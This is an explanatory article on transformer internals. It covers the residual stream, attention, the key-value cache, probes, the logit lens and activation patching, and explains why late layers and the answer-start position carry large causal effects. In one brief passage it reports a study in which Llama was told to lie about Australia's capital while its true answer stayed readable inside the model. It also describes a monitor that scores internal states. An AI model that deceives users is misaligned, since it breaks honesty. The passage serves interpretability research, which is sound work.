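# Why late layers and the first answer tokens carry so much causal weight in language models

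## How a language model reaches its first answer token

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampling routine then picks one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar processing steps, called layers, that build up a vector of numbers at each position in the text. To learn how a model arrives at an answer, researchers often replace or delete part of this internal state and measure how much the output changes. The size of the change is that part's causal weight. The largest effects often come from the late layers, roughly the last third of the stack, and from the position where the answer begins. This pattern follows partly from the transformer design itself and partly from what particular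 models have learned. Separating the two requires a fairly exact account of how a model produces an answer.

### From the prompt to a vector at every position

Suppose a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta, "What is the capital of Australia?" The question splits into seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the question mark. Before the model receives them, chat software wraps them in a template, a fixed frame of special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning instead of a linguistic one. Markers before the question open the user's turn. The question is followed by a marker that ends the turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. The model's own text starts after the blank line. *Can LLMs Lie?*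 (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same question and model for its main example, and calls the markers between question and answer "dummy tokens" because they carry no content.

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table. The lookup returns a vector, 4,096 numbers long in this model, which then passes up through the layers at its own position. Every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network). Each part takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running vector is the residual stream, also called the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in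 *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that complicates the algebra without changing the picture much. Written out over all $L$ layers, this becomes

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\right).$$

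In the Llama model, the final vector at any position is the original embedding plus 64 additions, two per layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The state at layer 25 may therefore contain information that layer 3 added, so finding information at layer 25 is little evidence of where it originated.

### How information moves between positions

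The MLP part works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs mainly transform features and retrieve facts, so the association between Australia and its capital plausibly enters the stream through them.

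Attention is the only part that carries anything from one position to another. It consists of heads that run in parallel, 32 per layer here and 1,024 in the whole model. For every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

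$$a_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O\sum_{t'\le t} a_{t,t'}\,v_{t'}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and $W_O$ is a matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the values and $W_O$ determine what information it moves. For example, a head at the blank line might put most of its attention weight on "Australia" and copy information that earlier layers wrote at that word.

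The condition $t' \le t$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The state at "Australia" is therefore the same whatever follows it. The state at the question mark can depend on the whole question but not on the template after it. Only the last position in the prompt can draw on everything, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it "the natural locus for any computation that depends on the full input". Attention also reads the states of earlier positions from the residual stream, so the stream is the only channel between components, both across layers and across positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets this out formally.

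The division of labour is clearer in a transformer with no layers, a case Elhage and colleagues consider. This model embeds a token and converts it straight into a prediction. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At the end of the Australia prompt, it could base its prediction only on the blank line.

### Logits, the first token and the second

After the last layer, the output matrix (or unembedding matrix) $W_U$ turns the final vector into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in this model. These scores are the logits, $z = W_U h_L$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays out:

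$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax exponentiates logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Each layer adds to the final vector, and the output matrix maps those additions linearly to logits, but the softmax then converts logits to probabilities nonlinearly. Experimenters therefore often report logit differences instead of probabilities.

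Suppose the sampling routine picks "The", the first word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The output matrix can be applied to the final vector at every position, so the model can predict the next token at each position in the prompt. The prediction at the question mark is for the token that follows it, the end-of-turn marker, and the prediction at "assistant" is for the marker that closes the header. Training uses these predictions, but when the model answers, the sampling routine uses only the prediction at the blank line to pick the first token.

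For the second token, the software appends "The" to the sequence and runs the model again, but only at the new position. It can skip the rest because the causal mask keeps the old states from changing. Attention at the new position still needs the keys and values of everything before it, and the software has kept these in a store, the key-value cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the contents exactly: for each layer and each past position, a key and a value that are linear projections of the hidden state there. *PrefillShare* (2026) compresses the whole procedure into two lines, which for the first two tokens read

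$$(y_1, C_n) = F(X, \varnothing), \qquad (y_2, \Delta C) = F(y_1, C_n).$$

A language model processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, which starts with an empty cache. This pass fills the cache and produces the first answer token. Each later pass, called a decoding step, takes in only the newest token and the cache, and produces the next token. It also adds one key-value entry per layer to the cache, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management.

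The pass over the prompt influences later text through both the chosen token and the cache. The token is fed back in as an ordinary embedding, which doesn't record how close the runner-up was. The cache stores a projection of what the layers computed at each earlier position, including information that the chosen token doesn't reflect.

### A map of the positions

With the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." the positions line up as follows.

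| Position | Token held there | Token its final state predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Question words | "What" to "Australia" | A guess at the next word, which nobody uses |
| End of the question | "?" | End-of-turn marker |
| Template tokens | End-of-turn marker to header-closing marker | The next template token |
| Answer-start position | Blank line | "The" |
| First answer token | "The" | "capital" |
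| Position before the commitment | "is" | "Canberra" |
| Last answer token | Full stop | End-of-turn marker |
| Post-answer position | End-of-turn marker | None, as generation stops |

The middle rows are easy to misread by one position. The state that produces the first answer token is one position before that token, on the blank line. That state fixes a probability for every possible first token, and the sampling routine then picks one. Rerunning the prompt with a different random draw leaves the state at the blank line unchanged, but the state one position later may belong to a different word. A monitor, meaning a system that scores internal states and triggers an action past some threshold, can act before the model has written anything if it reads the state at the blank line, but it has to read the next state to take the outcome of the draw into account.

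Papers have not settled on names for these positions. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) uses "answer position" for the final token of the template, which for Alibaba's Qwen3 models is a line break after an empty reasoning block. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) calls the corresponding position the "last pre-answer token", which is clearer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), the "answer-token hidden state" is the state at the end of the written answer, after preprocessing has removed the closing marker and any final full stop. In the Australia example, that would be the state at "Canberra", six positions after the blank line. When two papers report what an "answer" state contains, one can therefore be describing a vector from before the model has answered and the other a vector from after.

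"First token" is slippery as well. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, define it as the earliest meaningful token of the response, after any leading whitespace and control markers such as the one that opens a reasoning block. They write everything before it as a context $c(x)$ and split the probability of a response into the first token $F$ and the continuation $z$:

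$$\pi(F, z \mid c(x)) = \pi(F \mid c(x))\;\pi(z \mid c(x), F).$$

The second factor depends on $F$, so changing the opener changes the distribution over all the text that follows, even when the opener has almost no meaning.

"The" has almost no meaning here and leaves open which city the model will name. The commitment step comes five tokens later, when the state at "is" produces "Canberra". If the prompt had asked for a one-word answer, the state at the blank line would have had to produce the city directly, and the answer-start position would have been the same as the position before the commitment. Huan and colleagues use such a prompt ("Please answer in one word"). Short forced answers are convenient for measuring a single logit, but they also move a decision to the answer-start position that the model would make later in free-running text.

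### Readable, used and computed

Saying that a position "contains" the answer can mean that a researcher can read the answer there, that the model uses the state there to produce its output, or that the model computed the answer there. One of these can be true when another is false, and four common research methods provide different evidence about each.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a model's internal states to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true. A high score means that the property can be recovered from those states. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, multiplies an intermediate state by the output matrix, and lists the tokens that score highest. Both methods read the model's states without changing its run.

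Activation patching copies a state from one run into another, such as the state at "Australia" into the matching position of a question about France, and measures how much the output changes. If "Canberra" overtakes "Paris", the copied state affects the output under that swap. Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions at chosen layers, for instance from the blank line back to "Australia". If the answer changes, it depended on information passing between those positions at those layers.

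The Australia prompt shows that an answer can be readable at a position where the model outputs something unrelated. Huan and colleagues told the model to lie about the capital and applied the logit lens at the question mark. "Canberra", the true answer, became the top token in the late layers, then changed at the last layer to the end-of-turn marker that the template requires. They saw the same pattern when the model was answering honestly.

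Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, separate all three claims within one task. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a trivia question together with the model's own earlier answer, and asked it to state its confidence. (The states match those of the original generation because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point.) Probes could read both confidence and correctness at the line break right after the answer and at the token after that. Altering the state at the line break changed the stated confidence, but altering the state one token later had no effect, even though the information was readable there. The colon from which the model states its confidence was also decisive, but the model had not formed its evaluation there. Blocking attention showed that the evaluation reaches the line break from the answer tokens in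 layers 22 to 28, and reaches the colon only in layers 30 to 36.

Other studies also find that information can be readable in a model's state without having much effect on its output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the relation between a concept and its parent category was linearly readable in all four models tested. In the largest, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carried the relation often only weakly controlled which words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an older technique, amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and then checks how the model's behaviour changes. The probe's score was a poor predictor of how much the removal changed behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest one reason is that a state can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A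 probe can also succeed by detecting something merely correlated with the property or, if it is flexible enough, by computing the property on its own.

Null results from interventions need the same care. If a researcher deletes a piece of information and the output doesn't change, the model may not use that information, or there may be a second copy at another position or another path through the layers. When Kumaran and colleagues cut the link from the colon back to the line break in a long prompt, the cut had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred-odd template tokens in between. With a much shorter prompt, the same cut changed the model's stated confidence in about a fifth of cases.

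## What the transformer design guarantees before any experiment

Some results of activation patching can be worked out on paper. They follow from the way the layers connect, so they hold for every transformer, including one with random weights. Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, with $L$ layers in all and $T$ the last position of the prompt. The connections then come down to two equations, adapted here from Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*:

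$$h_{\ell,t} = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t}), \qquad p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_{L,T}).$$

Each layer takes input only from the layer directly below it, at the same position and earlier ones. The output matrix is applied to a single vector, the final layer's state at the last token, $h_{L,T}$. Information from the prompt can therefore affect the next token only through that vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) states in a footnote that the last-token state "alone drives next-token prediction" and that earlier states matter only insofar as they shape it.

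### Both ends of a patching map

In a typical patching experiment the two prompts have equal length but different answers, and a state from one run, called clean, replaces its counterpart in the other, called corrupted. If $z$ is the logit difference between the two answers, the usual restoration score, which Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, write out in this form, is

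$$R(\ell,t) = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Computing $R$ for every layer and position gives a grid, which papers usually show as a heat map.

The top row of the grid can be predicted without data. Overwriting $h_{L,T}$ with its clean value gives the output matrix the same input as in the clean run, so $R(L,T)=1$. Overwriting $h_{L,t}$ at any earlier position changes a vector that is not used again, so $R(L,t)=0$. The bottom row is also predictable when the prompts differ in a single token at some position $s$ before the last. Swapping that token's embedding turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so $R(0,s)=1$. At every other position, including the last, the two embeddings are identical, so swapping them has no effect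 and $R(0,t)=0$.

The causal mask also guarantees that patching positions before the changed token has no effect at any layer, because those positions hold the same states in both runs.

On any such map, the value goes from 1 to 0 across the layers at the changed token and from 0 to 1 at the last position. The transformer design therefore guarantees a bright spot in the late layers at the answer-start position, so the spot by itself tells a reader nothing more about the model.

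### A model small enough to compute by hand

A simple example model has two layers and three positions, and each state is a single number. In layer 1, position 2 adds position 1's number to its own, and position 3 adds 0.2 times position 1's number to its own. In layer 2, position 3 adds 0.3 times position 1's number and 0.5 times position 2's. Nothing else changes. The output is the number at position 3 after layer 2, which can stand for a logit difference.

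Suppose the clean prompt has embeddings 10, 2 and 3, and the corrupted prompt has 0, 2 and 3. In the clean run, layer 1 produces 10, 12 and 5, and layer 2 turns the last number into $5 + 0.3\times10 + 0.5\times12 = 14$. In the corrupted run, layer 1 leaves the embeddings unchanged, and layer 2 outputs $3 + 0 + 1 = 4$. The gap to restore is 10. Each cell below gives the corrupted number, the clean number that replaces it, and the resulting output.

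| State patched | Position 1 (changed token) | Position 2 | Position 3 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 → 10: output 14, $R=1$ | 2 → 2: output 4, $R=0$ | 3 → 3: output 4, $R=0$ |
| After layer 1 | 0 → 10: output 7, $R=0.3$ | 2 → 12: output 9, $R=0.5$ | 3 → 5: output 6, $R=0.2$ |
| After layer 2 | 0 → 10: output 4, $R=0$ | 2 → 12: output 4, $R=0$ | 4 → 14: output 14, $R=1$ |

Only the middle row depends on the weights. It shows that position 2 relays half the effect and that only a fifth has reached the last position after layer 1. If the last position copied everything from position 1 in layer 1, the middle row would be 0, 0, 1. If it did so in layer 2, the row would be 1, 0, 0.

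Scores can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. If layer 1 copies one and a half times position 1's number to the last position and layer 2 subtracts half of position 1's number, with no relay, the middle row is −0.5, 0 and 1.5. The middle row adds up to 1 in all these versions because the toy model is linear. Attention weights and MLPs are nonlinear, so in a real model the effects of single patches need not add up to 1.

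Larger patches can be guaranteed as well. If a researcher overwrites every position at one layer, all later layers receive clean input and restoration is complete, whichever layer it was. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on TabPFN-2.5, an 18-layer transformer that predicts values in tables, and recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. They read the result as consistent with "a highly distributed representation". It is no evidence for one, because a model that kept everything in a single position would give the same score. (Their results for individual attention heads don't rest on it.)

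*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports the corresponding case for columns. Gao and Gao gave models sentences labelled with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", swapped the labels throughout, and patched the keys and values at the label positions in every layer. The patch reproduced the effect of the swap exactly in all three models. A reviewer pointed out that this was guaranteed, and the paper now includes a proof by induction. Positions outside the patched set start with the same embeddings in both prompts. If their activations in the patched run match those in the swapped-label run at one layer, they receive the same keys and values from every position and so match at the next layer. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and the reviewer confirmed the result on random transformers. Gao and Gao conclude that the full patch "only checks the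 harness". The restricted patches were informative. In SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, the keys and values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 alone accounted for 53% of the effect.

### What is left to discover

The informative results in a patching map come from the layers between the two ends, because the transformer's design fixes the results at the ends. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) compares two patches on prompts such as "Calculate: 12+30 =" followed by a space. One patch replaces the last position's state with the state from a prompt with a different sum, and the other replaces the states at all earlier positions. A patch succeeds if the model prints the other prompt's answer. At the embeddings, the last token is the same space in both prompts, so the last-position patch must fail and the other must succeed. After the final layer, the reverse holds. The two success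 curves must therefore cross somewhere in between, and the experiment shows at which layer.

The handover from earlier token positions to later ones is often fairly abrupt where it has been measured. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a patch at the tokens of a swapped name restored 0.90 of the effect at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and nothing at layer 24, while a later marker position took over. In the weekday task of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), patching Llama at the token for the starting day stopped working after layers 15 to 17, and the answer appeared at the last position around layer 18. The transformer design guarantees that the handover happens by the final layer, but doesn't require it to happen halfway through the layers or this quickly.

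Patching the middle layers can also show which information has reached a given state. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) patched states between prompts with different texts and different questions. In Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 changed nothing and patches after layer 27 replaced the answer with the source prompt's answer. The paper describes both results as expected. Between those layers, a patch could make the model answer the source prompt's question using the receiving prompt's text, so the patched state evidently contained the question but not yet the answer.

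A whole-state patch can show where information is without showing how it got there. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) used such patches to locate the switch between answering from the supplied text and answering from prior knowledge at about layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The patches could not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 had brought the information in.

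High scores just below the top row also need some caution. Layers only add to the residual stream, so after a clean patch at $h_{\ell,T}$, corrupted information can get back in only when the remaining attention layers read earlier positions. One layer from the top, this can happen only once. Recovery at the last position will therefore usually be high in the last few layers, and Kumaran and colleagues say their own near-complete late recovery "is expected". How far down the stack it stays high depends on the model.

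Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in principle, a transformer can compress a whole prompt into one vector without losing any of it. For standard transformers with smooth activation functions and randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts give different final states at the last position with probability one, and gradient descent preserves this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. However, two states can differ by too little for a linear probe to detect. The paper's recovery algorithm also needs the states at every position of a layer, because recovering the prompt efficiently from the last one alone is still an open problem. Even so, the proof means that finding information about $X$ in the last state tells us little when $X$ can be computed from the prompt. A useful finding has to show how easily the information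 can be read, or whether the model uses it.

### From the first answer token to the rest

The bottleneck at $h_{L,T}$ applies to one token. The earlier split of a response into its first token and the continuation extends to every token of an answer $y$ of length $n$:

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y_1\mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{n} p(y_i\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The first answer token $y_1$ appears in the condition of all $n-1$ later factors, more than any other answer token. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra." the word "The" conditions six later factors and "Canberra" conditions one, the full stop. This gives an early token more opportunity to affect the answer, but doesn't guarantee a large effect. The size of the effect depends on how much the later probabilities would change if a different token took its place, which varies with the model and the prompt.

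The answer-start position affects the probabilities of later tokens through the chosen token and the cache. A choice among 128,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, whereas the cache holds a key and a value for every layer. If the choice was close, any later sign of doubt must come from cached states or a fresh computation on the prompt.

The cache does not include the final-layer state. Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values from $h_{\ell-1,T}$, so the last state that later positions can read is $h_{L-1,T}$. In the toy model's clean run, a fourth position could read the 3 and the 5 from position 3 but not the 14, which can affect later tokens only by influencing the choice of the next one. An edit to $h_{L,T}$ therefore has no effect on the rest of the answer unless it changes which token the sampling routine picks. An edit to an earlier layer can change the tenth token even if the first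 stays the same.

This gives researchers a way to separate the channels. They can hold the first answer token fixed, patch $h_{\ell,T}$, and see what happens to later tokens. Whatever changes must have travelled through the cache, and for $\ell = L$ the change has to be exactly zero. Rofin and colleagues use a related measure on fixed text. They edit a state at position $i$, record the shift $d_j$ in the predicted distribution for each later token $j$, and compute

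$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}},$$

the effect on all later predictions relative to the effect on the next one. Any final-layer edit that affects the next prediction has $Q=0$ by design. For features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, $Q$ varied widely, and those with extreme values in either direction were disproportionately about code and other formal structure.

Later positions can also read the question directly from its cached states, without going through the answer-start position. The final state at the blank line determined "The", but the design does not guarantee that it also determines the city.

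### Does next-token training explain the route?

The transformer design does not explain why so many models do their work at the last position when earlier ones could share it. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B can do short sums with all the input-specific calculation at the last token, and hypothesizes that training is the cause. The model learns to predict the next token at every position, and this dense signal may leave it no capacity for intermediate results that will matter only later. The paper suggests giving "important" tokens more weight in training as a possible remedy.

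The next-token loss is less short-sighted than that account implies. It sums over positions, and the loss at a late position depends on earlier states through attention. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j,$$

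where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j>i$ train position $i$ to be useful to later positions. Wu and colleagues call the result pre-caching when a model computes something of no present use because it will help later. Their alternative is that the features which help now happen to help later too, like a trail of breadcrumbs.

To show that pre-caching can occur, they built a task in which a two-layer model must sometimes output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs. The efficient solution is for layer 1 to compute the sine at each position, even though it doesn't help with the current output, and for layer 2 to collect ten of these values later. Models trained in the ordinary way learned this solution, but models trained "myopically", with the $j>i$ terms removed, did hardly better than always answering zero. So training on the current output at each position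 can put work at earlier positions, at least when there are too few layers to do all of it at the last position.

The evidence from natural language is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that myopic training raised the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 only from 3.28 to 3.40, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis, though the gap grew with model size in the Pythia models. Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap, from 2.53 to 3.29, in tiny models trained on children's stories. This may be partly because their version of myopic training also stops losses at later positions from updating the weights that produce keys and values at earlier positions, whereas Wu and colleagues allow those updates.

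For short sums, there is a simpler explanation than a lack of capacity. The last position sees all the numbers and has enough layers above the point where they arrive to finish the calculation, so starting earlier would do little to reduce the training loss. Telling the two explanations apart would take models that differ only in their training loss, and multi-token prediction provides a suitable alternative loss. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes extra prediction heads at position $t$ that are trained on tokens beyond the next one, usually through the same output matrix. In "42+20=62", with one token per number, a model with one extra head must predict "62" at "20". If the training loss explains the late calculation, patching this model should show the sum forming at "20" and the last position copying it. If the last position still did the whole calculation from the separate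 numbers, the loss would be a less likely cause. A sum of three numbers is a harder test, since the partial sum never appears in the text and no head is trained to predict it.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this one in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using a puzzle in which the model must choose which of two paths leads to a goal. A small transformer stayed at 50% accuracy when trained with next-token loss and reached 100% when trained to predict one extra token. In a two-layer version, the first layer learned to attend to the goal only under the multi-token loss. The training loss can therefore change which circuit a model learns, but testing whether it moves the calculation to an earlier position requires a separate measurement. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis.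 In its path-finding tasks, models trained on either loss encoded a good deal about future tokens before producing any output.

Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, were trained with multi-token prediction, according to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025). Comparing their patching maps with those of other models would take little compute, but the results would be hard to interpret because the models also differ in data, size and architecture. A better test would be to train matched small models, including a myopic version and one that gives answer tokens extra weight.

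## Evidence from activation patching

Many patching studies build on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which set out to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, recalls facts. An example prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which the model should continue with "Paris". The method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as written, and the software stores the state at every layer and position.
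2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the patched run, the software repeats the corrupted run with the same noise but overwrites one state, say the one after layer 15 at "Tower", with the stored clean state. The model computes everything after that as usual.

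Repeating the patched run for each layer and position fills in the grid. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, the restoration score is $(0.50-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)=0.5$. Meng and colleagues instead report the rise in probability, here 0.40, as the state's "indirect effect", and average it over 1,000 factual statements.

Their averaged map has two bright regions: the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which they call unsurprising, and the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which they present as a discovery. They then restored attention and MLP outputs separately, over several neighbouring layers at once because a single layer's output has little effect on its own. MLP outputs accounted for most of the effect at the subject token, while attention mattered at the last token of the prompt, where its average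 effect was largest around layer 32.

To test whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last corrupted token, Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject. The early site did not move. This pattern holds on average, but not for every fact. For "Madame de Montesson", the decisive token was "Madame", and for some other facts no subject token had a strong effect.

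*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar pattern in EleutherAI's GPT-J, except that attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token also had a strong effect. To test whether this attention helps recall the fact, the experimenters restored states at that token while holding its attention outputs at their corrupted values. The results suggested that attention there isn't important for recall. It probably assembles the pieces of the subject's name.

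Four years later, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in four models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens and let every position attend to every other. The paper calls the late site "expected because the prediction is read out there". In an ordinary transformer, the causal mask could explain the early site, because the last subject token is the first position that can attend to the whole name. LLaDA and Dream have no causal mask, yet their early site is at the same position. Dream started from the weights of Qwen, an ordinary language model, and may have inherited this pattern, so LLaDA is stronger evidence that the early site can arise without a causal mask.

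### Choices that change the map

A patching map depends partly on whether experimenters restore or damage states. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one. The results differ when a model stores the same information, such as a name, at two positions. If later layers need only one copy, restoring either one fully recovers the answer, for a score of 1, but damaging either one has no effect. If later layers need both copies, restoring one has no effect, and damaging one destroys the answer.

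Gupta and colleagues saw such a gap between restoring and deleting heads in TabPFN, the table-predicting transformer whose whole-layer patches recovered about 100% at every depth. On a task with the target $ab+c$, restoring single attention heads gave similar peaks for all three heads in a layer, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. Deleting heads gave a very different ranking. One head in the first layer had about five times the effect of any other, even though restoring that head worked best at layer 6. Claims that a layer "matters most" therefore need to specify the intervention.

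Experimenters also choose between whole states and the outputs of single parts. A whole-state patch replaces everything that the layers so far have written at that position. A patch of one attention output $a_\ell$ changes only that layer's contribution:

$$h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell + (a_\ell^{\text{source}} - a_\ell).$$

At the last position, whole-state scores usually rise through the layers and then stay high, because each state includes the earlier contributions. Scores for single parts can rise and then fall. Patching the whole state at the last layer always succeeds, but patching only that layer's attention output may not, since it may contain nothing relevant to the answer. Researchers can therefore use whole-state patches to find the layer by which information has arrived, and single-part patches to find which layers brought it.

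The choice of measure can also move the peak. Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of Australia in one word, the corrupted prompt asks for the capital of France, and an experimenter restores attention outputs at two layers. The table gives made-up logits for three possible first tokens and, for simplicity, probabilities calculated over only those three.

| Run | "Canberra" | "Paris" | "The" | Logit difference, "Canberra" minus "Paris" | Probability of "Canberra" |
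|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.867 |
| Corrupted | 1 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 0.016 |
| Patch at layer 12 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 ($R=0.50$) | 0.107 ($R=0.11$) |
| Patch at layer 18 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 ($R=0.38$) | 0.265 ($R=0.29$) |

The patching effect peaks at layer 12 when measured by logit difference, but at layer 18 when measured by probability, because the layer 12 patch also makes "The" more likely. Counting only the cases where "Canberra" becomes the top token would show no effect at either layer.

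*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports both logits and probabilities because each has different advantages. Logits can reveal that a part of the model lowers a wrong answer's score, which probabilities may hide because an unlikely token's probability is already near zero. Probabilities show how an answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary and are easier to compare across models whose logits have different scales.

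The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Noise can remove a whole subject at once, but it also gives the model embeddings unlike any it processed in training. Most recent studies instead swap states between two ordinary prompts with different answers. Both runs then use natural text, but the swap can reveal only information that differs between the prompts. Information they share does not appear on the map, however much the model relies on it, because the patch leaves it unchanged.

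### Swaps at the answer-start position

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied how models choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. In one task, the prompt states "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and lists four colours, so everything except choosing the letter is trivial. They ran each question with the right colour under A and again with it under B. Then they copied the last position's state from the B run into the A run, one layer at a time, and recorded the scores of all four letters.

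In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI, copying a state changed the answer from A to B only when the state came from layer 24 or above. Layer 24 was also the key layer on HellaSwag, a harder test in which the model picks the best ending for a passage, though layers 22 and 23 had small effects. Across the models in the study, one to three layers at the last position selected the letter, mainly through attention. The paper calls these middle layers, although layer 24 is in the last third of Olmo's layers.

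Both prompts contain the same question and the same colours, so the experiment shows where the model chooses the letter. It can't show where the model worked out that the colour was yellow. The experiment also used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so the map describes only how the model behaves when it answers correctly.

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) patches activations at two positions, which can show causal influence moving from one to the other. The prompts have a gap to fill with "able" or "unable", as in "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning." Changing "yet" to "so" changes the right answer. So that the conjunction alone doesn't determine the answer, the prompts also include sentences with negative verbs, where "so" goes with "unable" instead of "able" ("She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team").

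Each patch's score uses the restoration formula, but measures movement away from the original prompt's answer. Suppose the logit of "able" minus that of "unable" is 3 for the original prompt and −2 for the other prompt. A patch that brings the difference to −1 scores $(-1-3)/(-2-3)=0.8$. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, patching attention outputs at "so" or "yet" changed the output only in early to middle layers. At the last position, the effect came in later layers, and whole-state patches flipped the decision around layer 15 of 32. Replacing MLP outputs made little difference. The test set has only 30 hand-checked examples, so the layer number is approximate, but results for Mistral-7B were similar.

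The paper adds that swapping activations in higher layers "cannot reverse the output". Swapping the whole state after the final layer at the last position must produce the other prompt's answer, so the claim can't hold for every swap. It can hold for attention outputs, and for whole states at "so" or "yet" once later positions have attended to them. The higher layers may well be passive, as Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude, but the evidence is that these layers leave a swapped decision in place.

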